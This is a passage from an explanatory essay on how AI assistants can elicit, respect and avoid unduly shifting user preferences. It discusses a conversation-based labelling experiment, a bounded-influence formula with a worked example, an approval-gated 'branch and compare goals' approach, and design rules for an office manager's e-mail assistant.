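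The experiment can't show that the conversation uncovered what people had meant by respect all along. Participants labeled scenes only after the conversation, so it could have changed their definition and then given the system the new one. In interviews, several said the system's suggestions had led them to revise their ideas. The researchers could have separated the two effects by also having people label some scenes beforehand. The reflective version also had more of each person's words to work with, so a longer explanation from the participant, without suggestions from the system, might have helped as much.

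The conversations mostly moved from the abstract word "respect" to concrete features, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard or collected rubbish before picking apples. Blair and colleagues counted 12 such features. One participant used only one of them, and three used seven each.

The same approach would suit the office manager. The assistant could show her ten messages from last month and ask which it should have answered, and why. The assistant might learn that she wants to write to one difficult supplier herself. She would probably not have mentioned this if it had kept asking what she wanted from life.

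### Limits on how far a system changes its user

Two proposals from 2026 deal with the problem that questions can change the answers. Neither has had an experimental test.

Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should accept that AI systems influence people's preferences, and should set limits on that influence. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. They propose five constraints, which might apply to the e-mail assistant as follows.

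- Inner coherence: it should not set her layers of preference against one another, for example by helping her take on work that ruins the family life she is working for.
- Reflective endorsement: she should still approve when she looks back on what happened.
- Bounded influence: it should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, such as her belief about how long she spends on e-mail.
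- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The limit on influence is the most exact. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences she would be expected to have with the assistant and those she would have under some baseline, such as using no assistant. The designer limits both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps:

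Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t, and Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Suppose a questionnaire measures the weight she gives to family as 0.53, 0.56 and 0.60 in three successive weeks, and that it would have stayed at 0.50 without the assistant. The gaps are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.10, for a total of 0.19. If δ is 0.12 and B is 0.15, every gap is below δ, but the total exceeds B in the third week. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap, so it would allow the gap to jump suddenly to 0.10.

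Measuring the gap is harder than setting the limits, because nobody can observe what she would have wanted without the assistant. A company could randomly give the assistant to some users and not others, then compare their preferences, but this would estimate only the average effect across users. Limiting the size of the gap also treats good and bad changes alike. If the assistant helped her notice that she missed her children, that change would count toward the limit as much as an equally large change caused by flattery.

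Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, take a simpler approach and keep the goals a user is exploring separate from the goal the system has permission to pursue. They call this "branch and compare goals". The system starts from the authorised goal, creates alternatives, and uses prototypes or simulations to show the consequences of each. The user can reject them all. If the user prefers one, the system records the reasons but adopts the new goal only after someone with the authority to approve it does so. They write that learning or a changed recorded preference "does not itself authorise a deployed goal change".

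The office manager's authorised goal would stay "automate my e-mail" while she looked at the alternatives. The assistant could use last month's messages and calendar to estimate when she would have left work if it had answered routine mail, if she had read no mail after five, or if she had skipped two weekly meetings. It would use her remark about family to choose which alternatives to try, but would not change her calendar because of it.

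Zhu and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Comparing goals takes time, approval can delay useful changes, and people can only choose from the alternatives they see or reject them all. The last problem is serious here, because an assistant that offered only changes to her e-mail and meetings would never reveal that she wanted a different job. The proposal protects her better from unauthorised action than from suggestion. Designers could still adopt it now, because it requires a record of what she has approved but no measurement of her state of mind.

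### Rules for the e-mail assistant

The assistant should record the user's request, the end it serves, and how the two are linked. The Bloomfield jury is evidence that neither the request nor the end can be inferred from the other, because people could share a priority but favour different options, or favour the same option despite having different priorities. The claim that this record would help is a judgement, since no study in this literature has compared assistants with and without one. For the office manager, the record might look like this.

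| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Automate my e-mail |
| End | "More time with my family", in answer to "what would that make possible?" |
| Link | She thinks routine messages keep her at work until seven |
| Approved | Answer routine messages, but not clients, and leave the calendar alone |
| Next check | In two weeks: is she leaving earlier, and what does she want now? |

Noting the question next to the answer matters because the wording may have prompted it.

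An assistant should ask users how they would pursue a goal as well as why they want it. The evidence partly supports this rule. How and why questions draw answers at different levels of abstraction, so an assistant that asks only one kind will get a one-sided picture. Blair and colleagues' results also suggest that discussing particular cases helps a system predict what a person will approve. But the claim that asking both kinds of question gives a better target is only a reasonable guess, since each kind could simply influence the user in a different way.

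There is better evidence for asking again later, because changes made during a single session often fade, as they did in the job-offer and advice experiments. The assistant should repeat its original open question without first reminding the office manager of her earlier answer. If her answers differ, it should show her both and let her choose, because the later one isn't automatically better. That recommendation and the choice of a two-week wait are both judgements.

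An assistant should confirm an inferred goal before acting on it, mainly because the user has the right to decide. Even a correct guess about what she wants would not give the assistant permission to rearrange her life. Evidence does help with how to confirm. People can mistake a suggested goal for their own, so a "yes" to "you want more time with your family, don't you?" would be weak evidence of what she wants. The assistant should ask about a specific action and its downside, such as "Shall I decline Thursday's 5.30 meeting? Your manager will be there."

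Following all four rules for every request would take up the time she was hoping to save. Kanwal and Tran think requirements should grow with a system's influence, and Zhu and colleagues accept immediate changes when a choice is minor, reversible and well understood. The assistant should therefore file newsletters without asking, since a mistake would waste only a few seconds of her time, but check with her before it declines anything, because declining a meeting could lose her a client.
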